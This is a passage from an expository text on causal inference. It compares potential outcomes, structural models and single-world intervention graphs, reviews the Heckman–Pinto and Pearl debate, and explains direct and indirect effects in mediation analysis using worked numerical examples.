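Richardson and Robins proposed in 2013 to put potential outcomes on the graph itself. For the training programme, their single-world intervention graph takes two steps. The first splits the treatment into its natural value, T, which keeps the arrows coming in, and its set value, t, which takes the arrows going out. The second relabels everything that t affects as a potential outcome. No arrow connects T and t:

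Z → T ← V → Y(t) ← t.

The analyst can now use the usual path-blocking rules to find which variables are independent of Y(t), with the single addition that any path through the set value t counts as blocked. The path T ← V → Y(t) is open until she adjusts for motivation, V, so ignorability holds given V and may fail without it. The only path from the offer to Y(t) is Z → T ← V → Y(t), which is blocked because T is a collider. The offer is therefore independent of Y(t), as the lottery method requires.

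Single-world intervention graphs are so named because each one describes a single hypothetical world. Y(0) and Y(1) never appear in the same graph, so no graph specifies how they are related. The adjustment formula does not require this information, because it deals with one potential outcome at a time.

The graphs can also settle less obvious cases. Pearl's textbook says that a certain graph with two treatments does not imply that the second treatment is independent of the outcome among people with the same first treatment and intermediate result. An independence of this form justified the g-formula for the spring and autumn courses. Wang and colleagues split both treatments and show that the graph does imply this independence. The split graph gives it for the values that the intermediate result and the second treatment would have if the first treatment were set to t₁. By consistency, these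 are the recorded values for people who actually received t₁.

Heckman and Pinto's hypothetical model also includes both values of the treatment. T is the value the applicant chooses, and T̃ is the value that determines her earnings.

| | Single-world intervention graph | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Set value | t, a constant, with one graph for each value | T̃, a random variable independent of Z, V and T |
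| Outcome | Y(t) | Y = g(T̃, V) |
| Condition for adjusting for V | Y(t) is independent of T given V | Y is independent of T given T̃ and V |
| Link to the records | Y(t) = Y when T = t | The two models agree when T̃ = T |

Both keep the applicant's own choice, so both can represent the effect on people who chose to train. Richardson and Robins need neither a distribution for the set value nor the functions. Their approach also covers do-calculus. Wang and colleagues report that the results of do-calculus follow from independences on the split graph, repeated substitution, and the principle that a cause affects only its descendants.

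### When the two kinds of counterfactual coincide

A structural model can reproduce a set of potential outcomes without being the true model. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, therefore starts with potential outcomes and a structural model that describe the same records, assumes no other connection between them, and asks when Y(t) agrees with the outcome under do(T = t).

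Consistency says that Y(1), the outcome under treatment, equals the recorded outcome only for people who were treated. For everyone else, an analyst could add any amount to Y(1) without contradicting the data, so consistency alone does not make the three accounts agree.

Suppose that ignorability and positivity hold and that Y = f(T, X, U), where the outcome Y affects neither the treatment T nor X, and the unobserved causes U of Y are independent of both. De Lara proves that Y(t) then has the same distribution as f(t, X, U), with X left at its observed value. Under do(T = t), f instead takes the value X has after T is set to t. The two distributions are the same if the treatment does not affect X, and generally differ if it does.

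His example is a hiring process. Let T be 1 for men and 0 for women, X work experience and Y the score that an application receives. With numbers added, the equations are

X = 2T + U_X

Y = X − 2T + U_Y.

Men have 2 more points of experience on average because of social inequalities, and the process takes 2 points off their scores. An analyst who uses do(T = 1) lets experience change along with gender and finds an effect of 2 − 2 = 0. An analyst who assumes ignorability given experience compares men and women with equal experience and finds an effect of −2. The first analyst may conclude that the process exactly offsets women's disadvantage, while the second may conclude that it discriminates against men.

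The −2 is the effect of changing T only in the equation for Y. Econometric fixing changes T in every equation where T appears, including the one for experience, so here it gives 0, as the do-operator does. A follower of Holland would not accept gender as a treatment, and many users of potential outcomes would refuse to adjust for something the treatment affects. But De Lara cites published work, especially on fairness, that applies potential outcomes to attributes like gender. There, "had she been a man" could mean either kind of change, so researchers have to state which one they intend.

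Even if the treatment does not affect X, the agreement covers only one potential outcome at a time, so individual effects can differ, as they do between models A and B.

### Which equivalences are theorems

| Claim | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Structural functions determine every potential outcome | One solution under each intervention |
| Some structural model represents a table of potential outcomes | The table extends to every intervention and obeys composition and reversibility |
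| A causal graph implies ignorability given X | X satisfies the back-door criterion, and Y(t) is the outcome under do(T = t) |
| Separately defined potential outcomes have the same distributions as outcomes under do(T = t) | Positivity and ignorability given X, De Lara's conditions on the outcome, and no effect of T on X |

Pearl's claim that theorems carry over is therefore right for potential outcomes that obey the rules of structural models. He also defines Y(t) as the outcome under do(T = t), but De Lara points out that this is a choice that no theorem requires. An analyst who adopts this definition can derive ignorability from the graph, but one who assumes ignorability directly has to show separately that her potential outcomes describe the intended intervention.

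## What each account can and cannot express

Although the three accounts translate into one another under stated assumptions, their users still argue about what each can express. In one of the longest of these arguments, over Haavelmo's legacy, Heckman and Pinto claimed in 2013 that their hypothetical model, based on Haavelmo's work, handles economic problems that do-calculus cannot. Pearl (2013) replied in *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"* that fixing and the do-operator are logically equivalent, so any limits of one also apply to the other.

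### The effect on people who chose the treatment

Heckman and Pinto say the do-operator cannot express the effect of training on the people who chose it, because do(T = 0) deletes the equation that describes the choice. Taken literally, E(Y | do(T = 0), T = 1) is the expected value of Y among people whose training is 1 after everyone's training has been set to 0, and there are no such people.

Pearl's framework avoids the problem because, as in the three-step calculation of a counterfactual, it uses two models for the same person. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, defines counterfactuals for a unit u, meaning one setting of all the background variables. Y₀(u) is that unit's outcome in the model altered by do(T = 0). The original model gives the choice T(u) that the same unit makes. An analyst can therefore select units by their choice in the original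 model and average their earnings in the altered one:

E(Y₀ | T = 1) = Σᵤ Y₀(u) P(u | T = 1).

In the training programme, three groups choose to train.

| Group | Share of applicants | Earnings under do(T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers with an offer | 10% | 20 |
| Always-takers without an offer | 10% | 20 |
| Compliers with an offer | 25% | 16 |

Their average is (2 + 2 + 4) / 0.45 = 17.78, which matches the result of the coin toss in the hypothetical model. Heckman and Pinto mention that Shpitser and Pearl solved the problem in 2009, but describe the solution as adding special structure. Their criticism holds for expressions that contain only a do-operator, but not for structural causal models.

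With a yes-or-no treatment, the do-operator and the records are enough even without the counterfactual definition. Mean earnings if nobody trained, 16.20, are a weighted average over the people who chose to train and those who did not:

16.20 = 0.45 × E(Y(0) | T = 1) + 0.55 × 14.91.

The 14.91 comes from the records, by consistency, and solving the equation gives 17.78 again. If applicants could choose either of two courses or no course, the equation would have two unknowns.

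The remaining dispute is a matter of habit. Heckman and Pinto like their second model because, once it is written, every step is ordinary probability. Pearl calls that comfort illusory because writing the model requires knowing which variable causes which. Heckman and Pinto would probably agree, since they place the creation of a model outside statistics.

Pearl also thinks that deleting an equation describes many real decisions better than an imagined experiment does. A manufacturer who has based a product's price on its cost for years may decide to double the price, and the old pricing rule then stops operating. Deleting the equation describes this decision well, but a ministry that wants to know what its trainees gained still needs the old choice rule, because that rule determines who the trainees are.

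### Monotonicity and the three graph rules

Heckman and Pinto's next charge is that do-calculus cannot use assumptions about the form of a function. They apply Pearl's rules to the graph of the training programme and obtain

P(t | do(z)) = P(t | z) and P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z),

so the records show how an offer changes training and earnings. They also obtain

P(y | do(t), do(z)) = P(y | do(t)),

so an offer has no effect on earnings once training is set. No further step removes do(t). Monotonicity would help, but an ordinary graph has no place for it. The arrow from the offer to training looks the same whether or not some applicants are defiers.

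Pearl accepts this description but rejects the word "limitation", arguing that nobody calls multiplication limited because it cannot add. Researchers on graphs wanted to know what they could identify without restricting any function, much as Greek geometers wanted to know what they could construct with only a straightedge and a compass. Because do-calculus is complete, an analyst who cannot identify an effect with it knows that she needs some further assumption. If she can identify the effect, she may avoid making an assumption she does not need. In the front-door graph, for example, the effect can be identified without restricting the functions, even though treatment and outcome share an unmeasured cause. An economist might wrongly conclude, by analogy with the lottery, that she had to restrict them. According to Pearl, econometricians did not consider this case before 2012.

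The three rules are only one tool for working with structural causal models, which contain functions as well as a graph. In such a model, monotonicity means that f(1, v) ≥ f(0, v) for every level v of motivation. With that restriction, the complier effect can be derived by the same steps as in the potential-outcomes account.

Pearl lists linearity, monotonicity and separability among the assumptions that researchers can combine with graphs. Cinelli and colleagues agree that structural equations can include such restrictions. They add that monotonicity was hard to show on a graph until recently, when researchers proposed ways to do it, such as putting a plus sign on the arrow.

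The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but use the word "nonparametric" differently. Heckman and Pinto call the lottery model nonparametric and identifiable because separability involves no parameters, while Pearl uses the word to exclude separability and monotonicity also. "Identifiable" needs qualification too, because even with separability the programme's lottery identifies only the complier effect, not the average effect.

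### Vytlacil's theorem

In 2002 Vytlacil proved that monotonicity is equivalent to the separable choice rule, which compares a threshold set by the offer with each applicant's reluctance. Deriving the rule from monotonicity is the harder part. With a yes-or-no lottery, the analyst can do this by setting each applicant's reluctance to the lowest training rate at which she takes part.

| Type | Trains without an offer (rate 0.2) | Trains with an offer (rate 0.7) | Reluctance |
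|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| Compliers | no | yes | 0.7 |
| Never-takers | no | no | 1 |

The rule "train if the rate is at least your reluctance" reproduces every choice because everyone who trains at the lower rate also trains at the higher one. No single ranking could fit two applicants if one would train only with a bus pass and the other only with childcare.

The theorem means that economists who state monotonicity using potential outcomes assume no less than those who write down the choice rule. Heckman and Pinto argue that the two versions still differ in what an analyst can do with them. The choice rule includes the unobserved motivation, from which Heckman and Vytlacil derived each applicant's rank and the marginal treatment effect. An analyst who has only the two potential choices can sort applicants into three types but cannot rank the compliers.

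She can also use the rule to ask about a less generous offer that would bring in 45% of applicants. But she then has to assume that the same ranking governs offers nobody has made, and that does not follow from Vytlacil's theorem.

Heckman and Pinto's broader complaint is that users of potential outcomes do not model unobserved variables. Economists who study the returns to college, for example, worry about ability, which affects both who graduates and what they later earn. Nobody observes ability directly, but test scores measure it with error. Econometricians write equations relating several test scores to ability, use them to recover ability, and then adjust for it. The notation of potential outcomes can express the assumption that graduation is independent of potential earnings given ability, even if nobody has measured ability. If users of potential outcomes seldom start from such an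 assumption, the reason is habit rather than a limit of the notation.

### When price and quantity determine each other

The dispute over simultaneous causes has more mathematical content. In a market, the price affects how much sellers offer, and the quantity on sale affects how much buyers will pay. Let p be the price and q the quantity, with

p = 30 − 2q + a (buyers)

q = p − c (sellers),

where a stands for unusually strong demand and c for extra costs of production. When both are zero, the price and the quantity are both 10.

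The causal effect of quantity on price is the −2 in the buyers' equation, so each additional unit on sale lowers the price buyers will pay by 2. The effect may look positive in market records, because a change in demand can move price and quantity in the same direction. If demand strengthens and a rises to 3, both rise to 11.

The graph of this market has arrows from price to quantity and from quantity to price, so the standard rules of do-calculus do not apply. In 2013 Heckman and Pinto wrote that graphs without loops cannot, in general, be used to analyse simultaneous causes. In the abstract of the published version, they refer more narrowly to the limits of methods that use only the information in such graphs.

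An equation can still be replaced when the graph has loops, and Pearl says that the principle extends to simultaneous systems, although some computations become harder. He sets the quantity by deleting the sellers' equation. Heckman and Pinto instead change the sellers' costs, which appear in the sellers' equation but not in the buyers'. In 1943, Haavelmo had instead imagined a government that holds national income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, while the equations for households and firms stay the same. The table applies each procedure to a cut from 10 to 9 in the quantity that reaches buyers.

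| Procedure | What sellers do | Quantity for buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sellers' equation | Sell 9, whatever the price | 9 | 12 |
| Raise costs, c, from 0 to 3 | Offer 9 at a price of 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Government purchases | Offer 12, of which the government buys 3 | 9 | 12 |

Each time, the price rises by 2 when the quantity falls by 1. Heckman and Pinto write the middle procedure as a ratio of two observable changes:

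effect of q on p = (change in p when c changes) / (change in q when c changes) = 2 / (−1) = −2.

They think deleting an equation is unrealistic in many economic settings. If the government really abolished the sellers' response, buyers would face a different market and might change their behaviour. If buyers feared shortages and were willing to pay 3 more at every quantity, the price would be 15 instead of 12.

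Pearl replies to such objections that the analyst has asked the wrong question. If a policy has side effects, she should evaluate the whole policy, not just the change in quantity. This is a fair defence of the notation, but the analyst still has to find out how buyers would react.

Changing the costs gives the right ratio only if costs are absent from the buyers' equation. Suppose the extra costs come from a cold spring, which also makes buyers willing to pay 1.5 more. The price would then rise by 2.5, the quantity would fall by 0.5, and the ratio would be −5. The equations must also have a solution at both the old and the new costs. Econometricians call this condition completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of do-calculus.

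The exclusion of loops is therefore a mathematical limit of the standard rules, and later work has relaxed it. Whether to delete or shift the sellers' equation depends on which change would leave buyers' behaviour alone, which is an empirical question.

Heckman and Pinto also say that the potential-outcomes literature leaves out simultaneity, because SUTVA excludes interactions between people. Imbens argues that potential outcomes suit supply and demand well, because the quantities buyers would purchase at each possible price are potential outcomes. Who is right depends on the choice of unit. SUTVA fails if each buyer is a unit, because one buyer's purchases affect other buyers through the price. If each unit is a whole market, SUTVA requires only that markets do not affect one another.

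### Race, sex and obesity as causes

Heckman and Pearl agree that a cause need not be something people could change. For Heckman and Pinto, an effect is the change in a stable function's output when one input changes, regardless of how anyone might bring that change about. Pearl explicitly allows sex, race and genetic traits as causes if they affect the outcome through a social or biological process. Holland excluded such attributes because he considered the effect of a treatment undefined for a unit that could not have received it.

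Haavelmo, whom both Heckman and Pearl claim as a forerunner, was closer to Holland on this point. Pearl quotes a passage in which Haavelmo wrote that economists who set up equations have in mind an experiment "which we could at least imagine arranging".

The effect of lowering a woman's body mass index can depend on how she lowers it. Suppose her risk of heart disease, in per cent, is 5, plus 0.5 for each point of body mass index above 25, plus 8 if she smokes, minus 2 if she exercises regularly. A woman with an index of 32 who neither smokes nor exercises regularly has a risk of 8.5%. Setting her index to 25 and changing nothing else lowers the risk to 5%. But if she reaches 25 by exercising regularly, her risk is 3%, and if she reaches it by taking up smoking, her risk is 13%.

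The structural definition gives "the effect of obesity" a single value, a reduction of 3.5 points, which may interest a biologist who wants to know what body fat does. The woman can't use that value to predict what would happen to her under either plan, because each plan combines two changes. An analyst can calculate a plan's effect from the same function by changing both inputs at once.

Race is harder, because the analyst first has to say which function it enters. Structural notation lets the analyst write down a question about the effect of race, but doesn't make the question any clearer. One such function, in Imbens and Rubin's example, is an employer's response to the ethnicity inferred from a CV. Another would be a person's earnings after a lifetime of schools, neighbourhoods and jobs, but no experiment could show whether that function stays the same when only race changes.

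No theorem can settle this dispute, because the mathematics of potential outcomes allows both Y(woman) and Y(man), and Holland's condition is a rule about which questions are worth answering.

### Why economists rarely draw graphs

Imbens thinks graphs have had less influence in economics than they should have, and that they make some questions easier in models with many variables. He explains their limited use largely on practical grounds. Empirical economists rely on a small set of research designs, such as the lottery with imperfect compliance, each with few variables. Econometricians have worked out what each design identifies, so applied researchers rarely need a general algorithm.

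The literature on potential outcomes also covers estimation, including how to use the propensity score, a unit's probability of treatment given its measured characteristics. Imbens finds little in the main books on graphs about estimation or about where a graph should come from. He says an analyst can get answers from the method, but she must first supply knowledge of how the world works.

Imbens complains most about the lack of substantive empirical applications in the leading books on graphs, which use what Pearl himself calls toy models. Psychologists developed the regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, in the early 1960s. Economists ignored it for decades and adopted it in the early 2000s, after a few convincing applications. Imbens suspects that graphs need similarly convincing applications before economists adopt them. He notes some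 exceptions to the general neglect, including a 2019 discussion by Hünermund and Bareinboim of the benefits of graphs for economics.

Pearl had explained this more bluntly in 2013, saying that economists are "still scared of graphs". He also blamed a habit of assuming particular functional forms before checking whether the problem requires them. Pearl answers the question of where the graph comes from by saying that every causal conclusion depends on assumptions, and that other methods hide theirs in terms such as "ignorability". An analyst can even start without assuming any causal relations and ask which ones she would have to establish.

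Pearl also gives an example from economics, where many researchers test an estimate by adding or removing control variables and checking whether it changes. He cites a count by White and Lu, in which 23 of the 76 papers with data analysis in the *American Economic Review* for 2009 did so. The test makes sense only if the researcher knows which estimates should stay the same.

In the example of the course with the information evening, the raw comparison correctly gave an effect of zero, but adding attendance as a control moved the estimate to −2.1. A referee who did not know the graph might reject the correct estimate as fragile.

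Adjusting for a variable can remove one source of bias and introduce another. In one of Pearl's exercises, with eight variables, a background variable affects both treatment and outcome, so the analyst has to adjust for it. It is also a collider, because two other variables cause it, one connected to the treatment and the other to the outcome. Adjusting for it alone opens a path between those two variables, so she also has to adjust for a second variable to close it.

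This is another toy model, but Gorbach and colleagues describe a real study with a similar structure. Zetterstrom and Waernbaum studied whether very premature birth affects the risk of type 1 diabetes in children whose mothers did not have diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her diabetes and premature birth, while her genes may affect both her diabetes and her child's. Selecting non-diabetic mothers therefore means conditioning on a collider. Zetterstrom and Waernbaum showed that the effect in this group differs from the effect among all mothers. Gorbach and colleagues also cite simulation studies in which this kind of bias was usually small unless the relationships were strong and nonlinear.

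They also find difficulties for users of graphs. Suppose a couple's total income affects whether they receive a treatment, and the difference between the partners' incomes affects the outcome. If the two incomes are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the total and the difference are also independent, even though both depend on the same two incomes. Algorithms that infer a graph from independences in the data usually assume that such coincidences do not occur, so they can infer the wrong graph. Here too, a user of potential outcomes can adjust for the two incomes.

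A graph is therefore more useful to an economist in some studies than in others. If she has forty background characteristics and no random assignment, a graph can help her decide which to adjust for. It is less useful in a lottery with one offer, one treatment and one outcome, because she already knows what the design identifies.

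## Effects that pass through a mediator

The second of Heckman and Pinto's policy questions is how much of a training course's effect comes from skills and how much from the certificate. To answer it, an analyst has to divide the effect between two paths. The certificate is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from treatment to outcome. The part of the effect that passes through the mediator is indirect, and the rest is direct.

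*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) gives a legal and a scientific reason for wanting to know the direct part of an effect. In law, an employer accused of sex discrimination has to show that applicants' sex did not directly influence hiring, even if it affected their qualifications. In science, the example is a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make thrombosis more likely. The pill's direct effect is more useful to doctors in another country because, unlike its total effect, it does not depend on how many women would otherwise become pregnant.

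### Definitions and an example

In papers on mediation, A usually denotes the treatment, a its treated value and a′ its baseline value. M(a) is the value the mediator M would take if A were set to a, and Y(a, m) is the value the outcome Y would take if A were set to a and M to m.

The controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m), is the difference in outcome when the treatment changes from a′ to a while the mediator is held at a chosen value m, so there is one such effect for every m. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot remove the treatment's direct effect on the outcome.

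In 1992 Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland proposed letting the mediator take the value it would have had under one of the two treatments. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, describe Robins and Greenland's pure direct effect as the effect of the treatment when its influence on the mediator is blocked.

Suppose that everyone who takes the course gets the certificate and nobody else does, so M = A. Earnings, in thousands above what a person would earn with neither, are

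Y = A + 2M + 3AM.

Skills alone add 1 and the certificate alone adds 2. Together they add a further 3, perhaps because the better employers want both.

| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 0 | 2 |
| Course | 1 | 6 |

With a = 1 and a′ = 0, these four numbers give every effect.

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 6 |
| Controlled direct effect without the certificate | Y(a, 0) − Y(a′, 0) | 1 |
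| Controlled direct effect with the certificate | Y(a, 1) − Y(a′, 1) | 4 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 5 |
| Interaction | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′) | 3 |

The total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction, which here is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. To split it into only two parts, an analyst has to add the interaction to one of the pure effects, which gives either 1 + 5 or 4 + 2. The total direct effect (4) and the total indirect effect (5) both include the interaction, so they add up to 9.

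The certificate therefore accounts for five-sixths of the effect or a third of it, depending on which indirect effect is used. If the organisers stopped issuing certificates, trainees would lose 5, the total indirect effect. If they gave certificates to people who had not taken the course, those people would gain 2, the pure indirect effect. Without the 3AM term, both indirect effects would be 2.

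In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect of the drug is zero, because without the drug he would take no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, the pure indirect effect is also zero, and the whole benefit comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

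### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl renamed the pure direct and pure indirect effects the "natural direct effect" and "natural indirect effect". His natural indirect effect therefore holds the treatment at its baseline. Others use the same name for the total indirect effect, which holds the treatment at a. Examples are *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which is about language models. In the example, "the natural indirect effect" could thus mean 2 or 5, so the rest of the discussion uses "pure" and "total".

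### One person, two worlds

The pure direct and total indirect effects both contain Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome under treatment when the mediator has the value it would have without treatment. In the example, the organisers could produce this outcome by withholding trainees' certificates, since they know nobody would have one without the course. Usually, though, M(a′) differs from person to person, and nobody can observe it for someone who receives the treatment, which is an instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference.

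Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call Y(a, M(a′)) a cross-world counterfactual because it assigns two values to the same treatment. Experimenters could observe it in a person only if they could put that person through both conditions without the first affecting the second, as they can with Holland's lamp or a neural network.

The difficulty remains even with averages. Suppose a lottery assigns the course and everybody complies, but people can also sit the certificate exam without taking the course. The outcome is now whether a person has a job a year later.

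| | Share with a certificate | In work, no certificate | In work, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Course | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Suppose also that within each row, people with and without a certificate are otherwise alike. An experimenter who assigned certificates at random would then get the same employment rates.

To find the mean of Y(a, M(a′)), the analyst needs two rates among people who all take the course. One is the employment rate without a certificate among the half who would not have earned one on their own, and the other is the rate with a certificate among the half who would. She knows that 40% of all trainees would work without a certificate and 80% with one. Assuming that each rate is the same in both halves, she gets

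0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60%.

Employment without the course is 30%, so the pure direct effect would be 30 percentage points. This is an instance of what Pearl calls the mediation formula:

E(Y(a, M(a′))) = Σₘ E(Y | A = a, M = m) P(M = m | A = a′).

But the rates could differ between the two halves. The 40% who would work without a certificate might all belong to the half who would not have earned one, or all to the other half. The 20% who would be out of work even with a certificate might all belong to the half who would have earned one, or all to the other half. The mean could therefore be as low as 0 + 30 = 30% or as high as 40 + 50 = 90%, and the pure direct effect could be anything from 0 to 60 points. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds because they show how much of a precise estimate comes from the assumption.

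### What independent errors add

The assumption that gives 60% is cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⫫ M(a′), even when a and a′ differ.

In a structural causal model it follows from independent background variables, which writers on mediation often call errors. Let M = f(A, ε_M) and Y = g(A, M, ε_Y), with ε_M and ε_Y independent. Then M(a′) is f(a′, ε_M) and Y(a, m) is g(a, m, ε_Y). Each depends on a different error, so they are independent whatever the values of a and a′. The mediation formula then takes three steps:

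E(Y(a, M(a′))) = Σₘ E(Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m) P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E(Y(a, m)) P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E(Y | A = a, M = m) P(M = m | A = a′).

Cross-world independence justifies the second line. The third line requires only random treatment assignment, consistency, and no confounding between mediator and outcome within either treatment group.

Robins and Richardson prefer the weaker model behind single-world intervention graphs, which includes the assumptions for the third line but not cross-world independence. Under this model, the same graph and data give only the bounds. Identifying a pure direct effect can therefore depend on the untestable restrictions that independent errors add. Identifying an average effect does not require these restrictions.

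### Confounding that no experiment detects

Robins and colleagues use a hypothetical study of river blindness to argue that a realistic process could satisfy the weaker model and violate the stronger one, which assumes independent errors. Researchers select some people for a trial (A = 1) and randomly give half of them the drug ivermectin (M). People outside the trial (A = 0) can buy the drug from local shops. In some patients the drug triggers an immune response that damages their sight. Only trial participants can go to a clinic that treats this side effect, and the clinic's records are later lost.

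In an invented example, half the population is keen on medical treatment and half is reluctant. Only the keen people buy the drug outside the trial, and only they accept treatment at the clinic.

| Poor vision after nine months | Keen | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 40% |
| Drug, no clinic | 30% | 30% |
| Drug, clinic available | 10% | 30% |

Inside the trial, a random draw decides who gets the drug, so keenness cannot confound the comparison. Outside it, keenness determines who takes the drug but does not otherwise affect vision, because there is no clinic. The analyst therefore finds no confounding in either group. If she ran a new experiment that randomised both trial membership and the drug, the results for the four combinations would match her records exactly.

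The pure direct effect of the trial is the effect of making a clinic available while people choose whether to take the drug as they do outside the trial. Keen people would then take the drug and go to the clinic if they needed it, and 10% of them would have poor vision. Reluctant people would not take the drug, and 40% of them would have poor vision. The average is 25%, compared with 35% without a clinic, so the effect is −10 points. The mediation formula uses the trial's average of 20% for people who took the drug, which gives 30% overall and an effect of −5 points.

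Andrews and Didelez call a variable like keenness a cross-world confounder because it affects the mediator in one world and the outcome in the other. They describe a medical case in which walking speed mediates the effect of knee replacement on quality of life. A gene might weaken the natural knee, which would slow only people who have not had the operation, and also worsen surgical scars, which only people who have had it can get. No study has found a gene with all these properties, but several have found genetic influences on walking speed and on scarring.

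### Sequential ignorability

Applied researchers often justify the mediation formula with an assumption called sequential ignorability. It has two parts, which must hold for all values a, a′ and m:

(Y(a′, m), M(a)) ⫫ A

Y(a′, m) ⫫ M(a) | A.

A lottery for the course guarantees the first line but not the second, because people still get their certificates in the usual way. Ambitious trainees may be more likely both to pass the exam and to find work, and a trial that randomises only the course would not reveal this. Randomising the certificate as well could reveal such confounding as a difference between the new results and the old ones. It still could not test the second line where a and a′ differ, as the river-blindness study shows.

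Heckman and Pinto point out that, in structural terms, the assumption rules out an unobserved variable V that affects treatment, mediator and outcome. They consider this very strong and cite a way to weaken it when the analyst has an instrument, such as a lottery that decides who is offered treatment. Dippel, Gold, Heblich and Pinto (2020) allow one unobserved variable to affect treatment and mediator, and another to affect mediator and outcome, as long as the two variables are independent.

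Among people with the same treatment, the offer is related to the first hidden cause, because both affect treatment, which makes treatment a collider. The offer is therefore also related to the mediator, but not to the second hidden cause. This lets the analyst use the offer as an instrument for the mediator's effect on the outcome. For the training programme, the analyst would have to argue that whatever makes people enrol does not directly affect their earnings, which is implausible if motivation is one of the reasons they enrol.

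### Splitting the treatment into parts

Robins and Richardson's solution is to change the question to one that an experiment could answer. They noticed that Pearl motivated the pure direct effect with examples in which nobody sets the mediator. In one, the mediator is the aspirin that patients take for headaches caused by a drug. The manufacturer changes the drug so that it no longer causes headaches, and wants to know whether it will still work once patients stop taking aspirin for them.

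In one example, some smokers in a trial quit. Smoking (A) affects the risk of high blood pressure (M) and heart attacks (Y), and researchers want to predict the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes. N is exposure to nicotine and O is exposure to everything else in a cigarette. In the existing data, smokers are exposed to both and quitters to neither, so N = O = A. A person who switched to the new cigarettes would have N = 0 and O = 1.

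Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and that the other components do not affect blood pressure. Someone smoking the new cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a quitter and the other exposures of a smoker, so her outcome Y(n = 0, o = 1) equals Y(a, M(a′)). If blood pressure and heart attacks also have no unmeasured common cause, then

E(Y(n = 0, o = 1)) = Σₘ E(Y | A = 1, M = m) P(M = m | A = 0).

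This is the mediation formula again, although no one in the data has smoked a nicotine-free cigarette. The derivation uses no cross-world assumption and does not require specifying how to set a person's blood pressure. Once the new cigarettes are on sale, researchers can assign them at random and check the prediction.

The same approach shows the error in the river-blindness study. Being in the trial includes access to the clinic. If clinics opened to people outside the trial, who had already decided for themselves whether to take ivermectin, 25% of them would have poor vision rather than the predicted 30%.

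Pearl had considered adding variables of this kind to a model and called the technique unnatural, since his definitions apply to the original variables without it. His definitions are therefore convenient when nobody knows how to divide the treatment. But having to name the parts is a useful check. An analyst might divide the training course into teaching and entry to the exam, with teaching as the direct path. She would then notice that the division fails because teaching also helps people pass the exam.

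### Replacing the treatment in one equation

Heckman and Pinto express direct and indirect effects with T̃, the coin toss in their hypothetical model. T̃ can replace the treatment T in one equation or in both.

| Effect | Treatment in the mediator's equation | Treatment in the outcome's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Total | T̃ | T̃ |
| Indirect | T̃ | T |
| Direct | T | T̃ |

For the direct effect, each person's actual treatment still determines her mediator, while the coin determines the treatment that enters the outcome equation. Heckman and Pinto define the average direct effect as

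Σₘ E(Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)) P(M = m).

This is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of the mediator is in the data. Pearl's direct effect instead weights them by how common each value would be without treatment. In the employment example, the controlled direct effect of the course is 20 points without a certificate and 40 points with one.

| Direct effect | Share with a certificate | Value |
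|---|---|---|
| Pure (Pearl's "natural") | 50% | 30 points |
| Heckman and Pinto's, if half take the course | 70% | 34 points |
| Total | 90% | 38 points |

The pure and total values assume cross-world independence. Heckman and Pinto's value depends on the share of people who took the course, and would rise to 37.2 points if 90% had. It suits questions about the population as it is, but two studies of the same course could report different direct effects solely because they enrolled different shares of applicants. In a footnote, Heckman and Pinto also give a version that fixes the treatment in the mediator's equation at a chosen value t. When t = 0, this is Pearl's effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) treats Pearl's effect as a special case of a "standardized" direct effect, for which the analyst chooses the mediator's distribution.

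### The recanting witness

Independent errors are not always enough to identify the mean of Y(a, M(a′)). In one example, the variables are the course A, mastery of the trade L, the certificate M and earnings Y, and the arrows are A → L, L → M, L → Y and M → Y. The analyst wants to know the part of the course's effect on earnings that does not pass through the certificate.

In Y(a, M(a′)), the certificate takes the value it would have without the course, which depends on mastery without the course, L(a′). Earnings also depend directly on mastery, and for that effect mastery takes its value with the course, L(a). The result therefore depends on how L(a) and L(a′) are related in the same person. Andrews and Didelez show that the two share an error, so they are generally not independent. Measuring L does not help, because the data contain only one of the two values for each person.

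Suppose 60% of people master the trade with the course and 40% without it. Examiners give the certificate to exactly those who master the trade, and employers pay an extra 10 to anyone with both mastery and a certificate. Two models fit these facts.

| | Nobody is harmed | Some are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Master the trade either way | 40% | 0% |
| Only with the course | 20% | 60% |
| Only without the course | 0% | 40% |
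| Never | 40% | 0% |
| Mean extra pay with the course | 6 | 6 |
| Mean extra pay without the course | 4 | 4 |
| Mean of Y(a, M(a′)) | 4 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | −4 |

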